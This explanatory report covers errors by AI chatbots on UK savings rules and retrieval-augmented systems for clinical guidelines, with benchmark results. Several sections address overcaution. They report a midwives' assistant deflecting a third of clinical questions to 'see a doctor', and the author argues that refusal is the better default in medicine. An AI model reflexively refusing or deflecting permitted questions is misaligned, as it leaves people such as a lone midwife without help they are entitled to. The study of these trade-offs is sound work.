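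If the limit had instead fallen from £120,000 to £85,000 and the chatbot still gave the old figure, the error would again be £35,000. But she would leave her money where it is, and could lose £30,000 if the bank failed.

ChatGPT's ISA mistake is harmful because it overstates the allowance. A saver who followed its answer would pay in £5,000 too much. One ISA provider would normally refuse the excess, but providers can't see what a saver has paid in elsewhere, so someone using two could easily go over the limit. The extra £5,000 would not qualify for tax-free treatment, so the saver might owe tax on the interest, which would be £200 a year at 4%. The saver would also have to sort out the breach with HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority. If ChatGPT had said £15,000 instead, the saver would have broken no rule but would have left £5,000 of that year's allowance unused.

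For both limits, a figure that is too low is usually the safer mistake. Even the current figure can mislead if it is given without its conditions. The £120,000 limit applies to each person at each authorised institution, and one institution can own several banks. Someone with £70,000 in each of two banks owned by the same institution has £140,000 under a single limit, so £20,000 is unprotected. Jenkin also found that ChatGPT answered as if every provider belonged to the scheme.

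In its November 2025 Budget, the government announced that from 6 April 2027 people under 65 will be able to put only £12,000 a year into cash ISAs. The overall allowance will stay at £20,000, and they can put the rest into other kinds of ISA, such as those that hold shares. In March 2026, ChatGPT suggested that Jenkin put £20,000 into a cash ISA. That was within the rules at the time, but for a 40-year-old in May 2027 the same suggestion would be £8,000 over the limit. Articles giving the allowance as £20,000 will still look correct, because the overall figure will not have changed.

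### Deciding whether to search

Live search could prevent many of these errors, but only if the system uses it. In a typical setup, the developer gives the model a description of a search tool. The model can then respond to a question with either an answer or a search query. If it writes a query, ordinary software runs the search, and the model answers from the results or searches again.

The user can force that first query by selecting the search tool, as OpenAI recommends. A separate program can also sort incoming questions and send some of them to search. Otherwise the model chooses whether to search, based on training examples of which kinds of question call for it. "What is the best savings rate today?" is an obvious candidate because of the word "today". "How much are my savings protected by?" sounds like a question about a settled fact, which it was for years.

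Elbadry and colleagues found that a model can be just as confident in an outdated fact as in a current one, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether it should search. A model that searched only when unsure might look up an obscure building society's rules but answer the question about deposit protection from its weights.

Relying on users to select the tool has a similar flaw, because people who don't know that a limit has changed have little reason to look for a newer one. According to Laughlin, search options are often off by default. Developers could instead require a lookup for every question about a tax allowance, protection limit or interest rate, regardless of the model's confidence. This would make some answers slower and more expensive, but it would not depend on anyone suspecting an error.

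Chatbots often search the web. A commentator in MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* argues that someone who asks for the current UK state pension will probably get citations from the government's own website. That is plausible for a well-known figure, especially when the question includes the word "current". But Jenkin asked about the protection limit, an equally official figure, and still got the old one.

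### Working out how old a page is

Once a system has searched, it has to work out whether the pages it found are still current. It can look for a date in the text or web address, read the publication and modification times in the page's code, or use the date when a search engine first found the page. These dates can differ. A website may update a page's modification time when it changes a menu, and an editor may revise one paragraph of an old article and leave the rest unchanged.

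Jenkin's article gives two rates for the best instant-access cash ISA. Its comparison with ChatGPT gives 4.55%, using rates from 10 March 2026, and a table further down gives 4.66%, using rates from 17 March. Both were right on their own dates, so a single date for the whole page would be wrong for one of them. The article also mentions the £85,000 limit several times to explain that it is out of date. If a search system extracted only the sentence in which ChatGPT gave that limit, it would have a passage from a recent, reputable page that supports the wrong answer.

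A chatbot can give the wrong figure even when its source is recent. In December 2025 the FSCS limit rose to £120,000 for deposits but stayed at £85,000 for investments. A newly updated page could correctly contain both figures, and the right one depends on whether the person has a savings account or a fund. Official pages can also contain proposals that never took effect. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which sets the deposit limit, proposed £110,000 in March 2025 before deciding on £120,000 that November. A chatbot that relied on the newest official page it could find in the summer of 2025 might have reported the proposal as the rule.

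For facts like these, a system needs to know when a rule applies, which can differ from when somebody published a page about it. A small table of official values could record this directly:

| Rule | Value | Applies from | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit protection | £85,000 | January 2017 | Each person, at each authorised institution |
| Deposit protection | £120,000 | 1 December 2025 | Each person, at each authorised institution |

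Software can select the latest row whose start date has passed and give the model the value and its conditions. For a question about a bank failure in October 2025, it would select the earlier row. Somebody still has to maintain the table, but correcting one row is easier than correcting every old article on the web.

Savings rates change too often for a table updated by hand, so the system needs a data feed, a regular supply of structured records from a bank or a company such as Moneyfacts. Each record could include the rate, the size and end date of any bonus, the maximum balance and the time of the last update. Ordinary code could then remove accounts that don't accept the saver's £5,000 and calculate a full year's interest on the others. With those fields, the system would have had Chase's bonus and the £3,000 cap on the 5% account when it answered.

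Better information does not guarantee a better choice. *Money Talks* (2025) describes two pilots in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, tested chatbots for consumer guidance. In a simulation of choosing a savings account, adding a chatbot to a page of questions and answers did not help people choose the right one, according to Mortgage Solutions' *FCA research finds there are important opportunities with AI* (2025). Few people used the chatbot, and those who did were less likely to choose correctly. They may have been more confused to begin with, so this doesn't show that the chatbot misled them. The result is still a reason to test what people do after reading an answer, as well as whether the answer is right.

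### How often newer models fail

*Artificial Authority* (September 2026) is a larger and more recent test by Saturn, a UK company that sells AI software to financial advice firms. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. It put each question to each model five times, for a total of 10,890 answers, and reports an average failure rate of 57%.

Saturn has a commercial interest in this result because its software serves more than 750 advice firms, which compete with free chatbots for people's questions (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). That doesn't make the figures wrong, but Saturn chose the questions and set a strict marking standard, under which an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline.

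A rule like that turns modest gaps into a high failure rate. Suppose a question has eight required points and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of passing is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, which happens to match Saturn's average pass rate. The number of required points is invented, but the example shows that a 57% failure rate does not mean that 57% of what the models wrote was false.

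| | Failed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models (one of the 18 had been retired) | 57% |
| Easiest questions | 46% |
| Hard questions with several interacting tax rules | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | 39% |
| Best model, hard questions only | 67% |

Randall reports that out-of-date guidance accounted for 2.3% of failures and invented rules for 6.1%, which works out at about 1.3% and 3.5% of all answers. Incomplete answers were far more common, with 18.4% of failures leaving out a required figure, limit or deadline and another 37.1% incomplete in other ways.

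If these categories are accurate, more up-to-date sources alone would prevent only a small share of the failures. But outdated knowledge may also cause some omissions. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, summarising a Financial Times report in *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), says that some models left out tax changes that were about to take effect. Saturn could reasonably have counted such an answer as incomplete, even though a current source would have fixed it. Randall does not say whether the models could search the web, so we cannot tell from the test how much live search would have helped.

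Rare errors can still be expensive. 金融界 describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension tax rule wrongly, which could have left a user with a £17,500 charge from HMRC. In another, a model invented a rule that borrowers can stop repaying their student loans if they move abroad.

### What protection the user lacks

Someone who loses money because a regulated adviser gave them bad advice can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to compensate them. If the firm has failed, they may be able to claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS). Neither option is open to someone who follows the same advice from a general-purpose chatbot. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* warns that such users "are not covered if things go wrong". The ombudsman considers advice from unregulated AI platforms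 outside its remit, according to Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026).

If an authorised bank fails, the FSCS repays deposits up to £120,000, even if a chatbot recommended the account. But the saver has no claim over the recommendation itself, so neither the ombudsman nor the scheme can help if the chatbot's mistake leads to a £17,500 tax charge.

The FCA doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots, but says a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. Two systems could therefore give identical pension advice, but users would have a right to complain about only one of them. Gareth Fatchett of FS Legal Solicitors disputes this position in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), arguing that the FCA's conclusion about general-purpose AI needs serious scrutiny, while accepting that there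 are real legal complications.

In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 in the UK who owned investments or were considering them. Of these, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from the FSCS or the ombudsman if AI advice went wrong. The survey does not represent all savers, but it covers people likely to act on AI financial advice.

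The FCA has not proposed to close this gap with new law. Its *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), led by executive director Sheldon Mills, recommended that the FCA "secure and adapt" the boundary of what it regulates. The review proposed a study of general-purpose models within three to six months rather than an immediate extension of that boundary, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). In October 2026, the FCA's Sara Woodroffe said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

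That month the FCA asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of their financial information, according to *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026). In the FCA's survey, 73% already knew that AI can be inaccurate and 86% understood the need to check its sources, yet 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI. Another general warning about mistakes would tell most of them little. Telling them that they cannot claim compensation would correct a specific false belief, but they would still need to check for themselves whether a figure was current.

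## Answering from a national set of clinical guidelines

Siepmann and colleagues chose the hepatitis B guideline and attached it themselves. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds the relevant passages itself by searching 300 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the main body that writes clinical guidelines in the UK. The guidelines average 9,611 words and total about 2.9 million, more than any of the language models tested could take in one prompt. The system therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and its steps are typical of the method.

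### Preparing the guidelines

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each guideline into passages at its headings. It divides sections longer than 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) at a subheading or paragraph break and repeats 50 tokens on both sides of the cut. It merges pieces shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. This produced 10,195 passages.

Where the text is cut matters because recommendations often come with conditions. For example, NICE advises doctors to consider delivering a clot-dissolving drug through a thin tube to some patients with a blood clot in the large veins of the pelvis and groin. These patients must have had symptoms for less than 14 days, be in good functional condition, have a life expectancy of at least a year and have a low risk of bleeding. A cut in the wrong place could leave a passage that recommends the drug without the condition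 about bleeding. But very long passages mix several topics, so they match no single question well.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 in the best-performing model). Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

### Searching by meaning

Suppose a doctor asks whether to consider this treatment for a patient whose symptoms began a month ago. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the system compares it with all 10,195 passage vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

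cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A · B is the first number in A times the first in B, plus the second times the second, and so on. |A| is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In an example where each vector has two numbers, the question is (3, 4), which has length 5. A passage on clot treatment is (8, 6), with length 10, and a passage on hormone replacement therapy is (12, −5), with length 13.

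- Clot treatment: (3 × 8 + 4 × 6) / (5 × 10) = 48/50 = 0.96
- Hormone replacement: (3 × 12 − 4 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 16/65 = 0.25

The clot passage ranks first. The NICE system scales every vector to length 1 in advance, so it can skip the division. The question becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the clot passage becomes (0.8, 0.6), and their dot product is again 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

A high score means only that the passage is on the right topic. The language model still has to infer from the passage that the answer is no, because this patient has had symptoms for too long to meet NICE's conditions.

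### Searching by keyword

The system also runs a keyword search called BM25, which is useful in medicine because rare terms such as drug names carry so much of the meaning. Each word in the question adds this much to a passage's score:

rarity × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/M))

Here f is how often the word appears in the passage, L is the passage's length and M is the average passage length. The setting k₁ controls how much repetition counts, and b controls how much length counts. Rarity is ln((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1), where N is the number of passages and n is how many contain the word. In this corpus, a word found in 10 passages has a rarity of 6.9, and one found in 5,000 has 0.7.

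Each repetition of a word adds less to the passage's score. With k₁ at 1.5 and a passage of average length, the rest of the formula gives 1 for one appearance and 1.43 for two, and it always stays below 2.5.

### Merging and reranking

The two searches score passages on different scales, so the system combines their rankings rather than their scores. A passage gets w/(k + rank) from each search, where w is the weight given to that search and k is a constant. With k at 60 and both weights at 1, a passage ranked 1st by meaning and 10th by keyword gets 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. A passage ranked 3rd by both searches gets 2/63 = 0.0317, so it ranks higher.

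A second model, the reranker, reorders the top 15 passages. The embedding model processes the question and the passages separately, which is fast because the passage vectors already exist. The reranker processes the question together with each passage, so it can account for how they relate, but this takes too much time and computation to do for the whole corpus.

The ten best passages go into the prompt with the question. The model is instructed to use only information in those passages, to keep any tables and relevant links, and, if nothing in the passages is relevant, to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found." For the patient with the month-old clot, a good answer would explain that NICE's recommendation covers only symptoms that have lasted less than 14 days, and would link to section 1.6.1 of guideline NG158 so that the doctor can check. An answer takes about 5 to 10 seconds and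 costs about 1.5 US cents.

### How often the search finds the right passage

To test the search, Lewis and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, read each clinically relevant passage and write a question that the passage would answer. They used 15% of the question-passage pairs to tune the keyword search and the other 7,901 to measure how often each search method found the original passage.

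| Search method | Right passage ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 48.2% | 80.6% | 88.7% |
| Meaning | 71.8% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| Both, merged | 69.9% | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| Both, merged and reranked | 81.0% | 98.2% | 99.1% |

Merging the results of keyword search and search by meaning put the right passage first slightly less often than search by meaning alone. Most of the improvement came from reranking, but nobody reranked the results of search by meaning alone, so we can't tell whether the keyword search was worth including.

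Real questions are likely to be harder than questions written from a passage, which tend to share the passage's wording and always have an answer in the corpus. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 85 questions that two radiologists wrote about two German guidelines on strokes and narrowed neck arteries. Retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini from 20.0% correct to 57.6%, and the best model reached 70.6%. The researchers traced 80% of the wrong answers to retrieval problems, such as passages about the wrong procedure and tables that became unreadable when software extracted them from the PDF.

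Keyword search also did best in that study. It found the right passage in its top five results 82.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the best embedding model, though the difference could be due to chance. A hospital building its own system would therefore have to test the search on its own documents and its doctors' questions. Poor passages can make answers worse, and *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reports that conventional retrieval can lower the quality of medical answers.

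### How good the written answers are

To evaluate the answers, Lewis and colleagues put together 70 questions with reference answers from the guidelines. They measured faithfulness with RAGAS, a software framework in which a language model checks whether the source text supports each claim in an answer.

| Model | Faithfulness without retrieval | With ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| O4-Mini | 34.8% | 99.5% |
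| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 55.0% | 98.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88.3% when it could search NICE's website but not the prepared passages. Meditron3-8B, a model with extra medical training, scored 43.0% without retrieval.

The low scores in the first column show that a doctor could not have checked many of O4-Mini's claims against NICE. An unfaithful claim can still be true, so the scores do not establish that most of the claims were false.

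Seven clinicians from the National Health Service (NHS) then rated the answers two of the models gave with retrieval. They scored each answer as complete, partial or wrong, and marked it as safe or unsafe. The paper does not define "unsafe" any further.

| Average per clinician, out of 70 answers | O4-Mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 65.6 | 68.3 |
| Partial | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |
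| Unsafe | 3.0 | 1.0 |

O4-Mini had the highest faithfulness score, but the clinicians marked three times as many of its answers unsafe as they did for GPT-4.1. Most of the unsafe answers left something out, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening, and RAGAS does not measure completeness. Even at GPT-4.1's lower rate, a hospital whose staff asked 1,000 similar questions a day would get about 14 unsafe answers a day.

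Lewis and colleagues conclude that retrieval greatly reduces fabrication, but that clinicians should always read the cited passages and make the final decision. Their results support this. They also suggest that medical systems should favour models like GPT-4.1, which answer without a separate reasoning stage, over reasoning models like O4-Mini, but one model of each kind and 70 questions are not enough evidence for that. The clinicians also didn't rate any answers written without retrieval, so their ratings can't show how much safer retrieval made the answers.

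### The same models with and without a guideline

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison. They asked five models 50 questions about a 156-page German guideline on oral cancer, with and without retrieval from it. Their search closely resembles the NICE system's. It merges vector and BM25 rankings and then reranks the results, but passes five passages to the model instead of ten. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers without being told which model wrote each one or whether that model had used the guideline.

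| Model | Answers with hallucinations, without → with retrieval | Change in accuracy (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% → 4% | +0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% → 6% | +0.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% → 4% | +0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 28% → 4% | +0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% → 2% | +0.36 |

Hallucinations fell from 42% to 4% overall. The accuracy gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek were small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because both models' accuracy scores were already above 4. A hospital that uses a strong model may therefore benefit more from fewer invented details than from improved accuracy.

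Three surgeons also rated the answers and found a similar average accuracy gain of 0.61 points. Software removed the citations to hide which answers had used the guideline, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, so their expectations could have influenced their scores. Claude's grades don't fully solve this problem, because the researchers validated them against the same surgeons' ratings.

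The drop in hallucinations is better evidence because it is based on a yes-or-no comparison with a reference answer. Answers with retrieval were much shorter (264 words on average, down from 484), which gives fewer opportunities for mistakes, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for length. When they gave DeepSeek the exact section it needed, it scored 4.96 out of 5 with no hallucinations, so some of its remaining errors came from the search.

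### Ranking recommendations above background text

The NICE system gives equal weight to a formal recommendation and a paragraph of background if they match the question equally well. *ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) instead orders material by type. A language model first picks the section of the American Diabetes Association's 2025 standards of care that fits the question. ClinicBot then collects that section's recommendations, which carry grades for the strength of their evidence, followed by its tables of diagnostic criteria and then its explanatory text.

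This keeps the most authoritative material at the top, but it depends heavily on the first step. If that step sends a question about a pregnant woman with kidney disease to the pregnancy section, the system cannot retrieve the kidney recommendations.

A separate check then rejects any claim without a citation and requires every threshold in the answer to match the source exactly. If the section lacks the evidence, the user should get the message "Insufficient guideline evidence for this question."

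ClinicBot's own demonstration shows how an answer can pass such a check and still be wrong. The patient is a 45-year-old man with a fasting blood glucose of 130 milligrams per decilitre. ClinicBot retrieves the prediabetes range, 100 to 125, but its answer to the doctor classifies 130 as prediabetes. That value is in the diabetes range, which starts at 126, though a diagnosis normally needs a second test to confirm it. Matching the thresholds confirms that the range was copied correctly but doesn't test whether 130 falls within it, which a line of ordinary code could do.

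Nananukul and Kejriwal report that ClinicBot answered 30 questions with 96% accuracy. They counted 19 fully correct answers and 10 incomplete ones as accurate, and the remaining answer was wrong. They describe the missing details, such as second-choice drugs, as non-critical. ClinicBot's accuracy was 63% if only the fully correct answers are counted.

Another way to avoid losing conditions is to quote the guidelines word for word. Lewis and colleagues describe a chatbot for University College London Hospitals that displays only verbatim extracts. It found all the critical information in a test that covered just six short documents.

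### What a closed corpus secures and leaves out

All these systems search a closed corpus, a fixed set of chosen documents, so users know who wrote the advice and never get a forum post in place of a guideline. The developer can also record which version the system used. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that does this thoroughly. Each of its 87 source documents has a checksum, a code that changes if anyone alters the file, and each passage has its source, page number and an identifier attached. An investigator can therefore trace a wrong answer to the exact text behind it.

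The corpus can also go out of date. Lewis and colleagues downloaded NICE's guidelines on 16 July 2025, so their system would miss any later revision. Updating the corpus doesn't require retraining the model, but someone has to notice the revision, load it and remove the old passages. The review *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends testing how such systems perform after guideline updates before doctors use them. The tests described here don't do that. The oral cancer benchmark, for instance, took both its passages and its reference answers from a guideline dated March 2021, so a high score shows agreement with that version, whether or not it is still current.

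The system can't answer some questions because of how its developers chose the documents. The corpus contains 300 of the 2,164 documents NICE supplied, and it excludes NICE's technology appraisals, which assess whether the NHS should use particular drugs and devices. A doctor who asks about a new cancer drug might get no answer even though NICE has published one.

Other questions go beyond any guideline. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned published reports of unusual patients into 639 questions about what to do when standard options run out. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly from its weights and up to 82% after searching 53,617 case reports. Those reports included the source of each question, so a doctor with a truly new case should expect a smaller gain. Still, a corpus limited to guidelines would contain few of these answers.

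Questions about patients with several conditions are also difficult to answer. The treatment for one disease may be harmful in another, and the warnings may be in separate guidelines. The NICE search ranks passages only by how well they match the question, so all ten retrieved passages could come from the guideline on the main complaint. Lewis and colleagues wrote each of their 70 questions to be answerable from a single guideline, and they say that questions needing several sources still require testing.

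### When the corpus holds no answer

The search returns the closest passages it finds even when none is relevant, so something else has to detect that they don't answer the question. Lewis and colleagues rely on an instruction in the prompt for this, and acknowledge that they did not properly test whether it works.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the supplied text as sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. A passage that gives the adult dose of a drug is relevant to a question about a child's dose, but insufficient. In the paper's test, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency in 115 examples and agreed with human labels on 93% of them, without seeing the right answers. A system could run a check like this before writing an answer. The check would not catch an error in the source, though, because an outdated guideline can contain everything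 needed for a definitive but outdated answer.

Their tests also showed that giving models passages can make them less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages but only 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%. When the passages were insufficient, models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, by guessing or by using what they learned in training. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against refusing every such question, and combine the sufficiency check with the model's confidence. That makes sense for trivia, but refusing is the better default in medicine because a doctor has no way to tell which of these answers are correct.

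Those models date from 2024, but the problem persists in more capable ones. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of answerable medical questions correctly, but when "I don't know" was the right choice, it chose that answer only 8.6% of the time. Many of those questions were about an organ that does not exist. The model had no documents and no warning that some questions were unanswerable.

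Clear instructions can greatly reduce unsupported claims. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models three-part questions, mostly about UK immigration and studying abroad, with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims in answering 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to say which parts it didn't cover reduced these rates to 0% and 6%.

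The instructed models still tended to overstate the source. For example, the source gave 6.5 as the English test score required for most programmes, but an answer gave it as the required score without that qualification. With a clinical guideline, the same error could change "consider" to "give". Mohammadi also found that RAGAS, the measure used for the NICE system, counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim, so the system would score lower for correctly refusing to answer.

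Instructions to abstain work less well when a passage contains a plausible but wrong answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models to abstain if the passages lacked the information. The models answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when one passage contained a planted false answer. Larger models have trouble too. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models on flawed passages, and even leading models handled refusals correctly less than half the time when the task involved several documents.

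Refusing too often is also a problem. The model in Ren's assistant initially responded to 33% of one set of clinical questions with little more than advice to see a doctor. That is of little use to a midwife, who may be the only professional present. A new prompt cut these responses to 3% and raised the share of key facts included in the answers from 14% to 28%, but potentially harmful answers also rose, from 12.8% to 15.7%.

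A system can reduce this trade-off by answering the parts of a question it has evidence for and being specific about the rest. "No relevant NICE guidelines were found" could lead a doctor to think that NICE has no advice on a drug, when the advice is in an appraisal the system did not search. A more useful message would tell the doctor that the search covered 300 guidelines as of 16 July 2025 but not the appraisals, and would link to the appraisals.

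## When retrieved passages made medical answers worse

The NICE and oral cancer tests used questions that their documents could answer. When patients and doctors ask their own questions, a search of a large medical library may find little that helps. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, a team led from Yale by Hyunjae Kim and Qingyu Chen had 18 medical experts trace what happens to answers in those conditions.

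The team used 200 questions, half from patients writing to an online medical service and half from practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open-weight model, each answered every question with and without retrieval, which produced 800 answers. The experts made more than 80,000 judgements about the passages, citations and answers. Both models date from 2024, but the researchers also ran automatically scored tests on newer ones.

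The search was modelled on those in 29 published medical systems and covered 23.9 million PubMed articles, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls, a reference work for medical education. The 16 best matches went into the prompt. The corpus is far broader than NICE's 300 guidelines, and much of it has nothing to do with treating patients.

### What a good answer had to contain

Each question had a list of "must-have statements", the facts a correct answer must include, to give the experts a fixed standard. Doctors had already marked these for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o extracted them from the published explanations for the exam questions. The lists contained 1,925 statements in total, nearly ten per question.

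A passage counted as relevant only if it fully or partly supported at least one must-have statement. In one example used to train the experts, the statement was that permethrin cream is a topical treatment for scabies. A passage saying that doctors usually treat scabies with topical permethrin or oral ivermectin fully supports it. In another example, a passage lists causes of pain in the lower right abdomen, including ovarian cysts, but doesn't mention appendicitis. That passage is on topic but doesn't support the statement that appendicitis is a possible cause.

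The experts checked retrieval, selection and the final answer. Medical students and recent graduates judged whether the 16 retrieved passages were relevant and how many of the required facts the passages supported. They also matched the model's citations to the passages to see whether it had used the relevant ones. Residents and clinical fellows marked each statement in the final answer as true or false and checked which required facts the answer included.

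### From sixteen passages to three facts

Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, or about 3.5 of the 16 for each question. None were relevant for 31% of the questions. This happened more often with exam questions (37%) than with patients' questions (25%), probably because exam questions contain long case histories, with many incidental details that the search can match.

The average question in this study needs about ten facts. The 16 retrieved passages together support about four of them (40.7%), and the passages GPT-4o cites support about three (30.6%). An earlier version of the paper reported a lower figure for the retrieved passages, 33%.

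Without any passages, GPT-4o stated six or seven of the ten facts, more than the search found support for. A system following the NICE instruction to use only the retrieved passages could have stated at most about four.

The drop from four facts to three happened during passage selection. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer. It used about half of the relevant passages available, and Llama used little more than a quarter.

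Llama also added references that were not in the retrieved passages. These made up about 38% of its citations, and the researchers could not confirm 77% of them. The unconfirmed references often had invented titles or authors. For GPT-4o, the figures were 10% and 13%. A reader who sees a numbered reference list under an answer could easily assume that the search found every source on it.

GPT-4o's statements were usually true even when they cited an irrelevant passage (95.2%, compared with 97.1% when they cited a relevant one). The strict definition of relevance partly explains this, because a passage can support a true side remark without supporting any required fact. Irrelevant passages hurt Llama's accuracy more, lowering it from 93.8% to 85.5%.

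### Distraction and omission

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were entirely factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Answers contained about 20 checkable statements on average, and a single false statement meant that an answer did not count as entirely factual. The share of individual statements that were true fell by less than two percentage points for both models.

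GPT-4o's six-point drop is 12 answers out of 200, which could be due to chance. The experts also agreed only moderately about which statements were true. These results are better evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did harm. But scores also fell in the larger exam tests in the same paper. On MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions, GPT-4o scored 92.2% unaided and lower with retrieval, however many passages the researchers gave it.

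Some of the errors came from distraction, where a retrieved passage led the model to the wrong answer. One patient asked for the safest single dose of Advil, a brand of ibuprofen. With retrieval, GPT-4o replied that 400 mg was the safest dose. Several of the retrieved studies had used 400 mg as a standard single dose for adults, but that doesn't make it safer than a smaller dose.

Another patient asked whether poison ivy spreads from person to person. The search returned passages about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama then described the character. Wikipedia is a likely source of such passages, which a corpus of clinical guidelines would not have contained.

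The ibuprofen error is harder to prevent, because the studies were real, medical and about the right drug. GPT-4o made a similar mistake with a blood test. It judged a prolactin level of 28 nanograms per millilitre to be normal without retrieval but abnormal with it, apparently because a retrieved passage gave 25 as the upper limit. As in the bromide case, the source was accurate but didn't fit the context of the question.

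The other problem was that when the passages lacked a required fact, the models became less likely to mention it, even if they could state it without retrieval. The table shows how often each model stated a required fact, first without retrieval and then with it.

| Required fact | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| In a passage the model cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| In a passage the model did not cite | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
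| In none of the 16 passages | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

Retrieval helped as intended in the top row, but that row covers only about 31 of every 100 required facts for GPT-4o, while the bottom row covers about 59. A gain of 3.5 points on 31 facts adds about one fact, and the losses in the other two rows remove nearly two. GPT-4o's completeness barely changed overall, and Llama's fell by 5.4 points.

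The prompt allowed both models to use references from outside the passages, so it did not cause them to leave facts out. Kim and colleagues suggest that the other passages distracted them. Suppose that, when asked about scabies, a model would normally say that the rest of the household needs treatment too. Given 16 passages about drug doses, it might write a well-referenced answer about doses and never mention the household. Even if every sentence were true, the patient could catch scabies again from an untreated relative.

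### Rewriting the query and filtering the passages

Kim and colleagues tried two repairs that leave the model and the search engine unchanged. In the first, which addresses poor search results, the model drafts an answer with its reasoning, and the system uses that draft as the search query. A draft about poison ivy would probably mention a rash and an oil on the plant's leaves, which match medical passages much better than they match the film. On MedQA questions, this method raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%, as judged by the researchers' own filter.

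The method depends on the draft being roughly right. If the model mistakes one disease for another, the system will use its draft to search for evidence about the wrong disease.

The second repair is that filter, a separate model that reads each passage alongside the question and discards passages without supporting evidence. GPT-4o, without training for this task, kept only 32% of the relevant passages, so the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on their experts' judgements. The trained filter kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of what it kept was relevant. For a typical question with 16 passages, 3.5 of them relevant, it would keep about four, two of them relevant, which removes most of the distracting passages but also some of the evidence.

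The table shows the best results with both repairs on five sets of exam questions.

| Exam questions | Llama-3.1-8B, unaided | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval with both repairs | GPT-4o, change from unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 76.2% | no gain |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 73.8% | 80.0% | no gain |
| MMLU-Pro (medical subjects) | 62.0% | 63.1% | no gain |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 64.8% | +3.4 |
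| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 21.8% | +6.6 |

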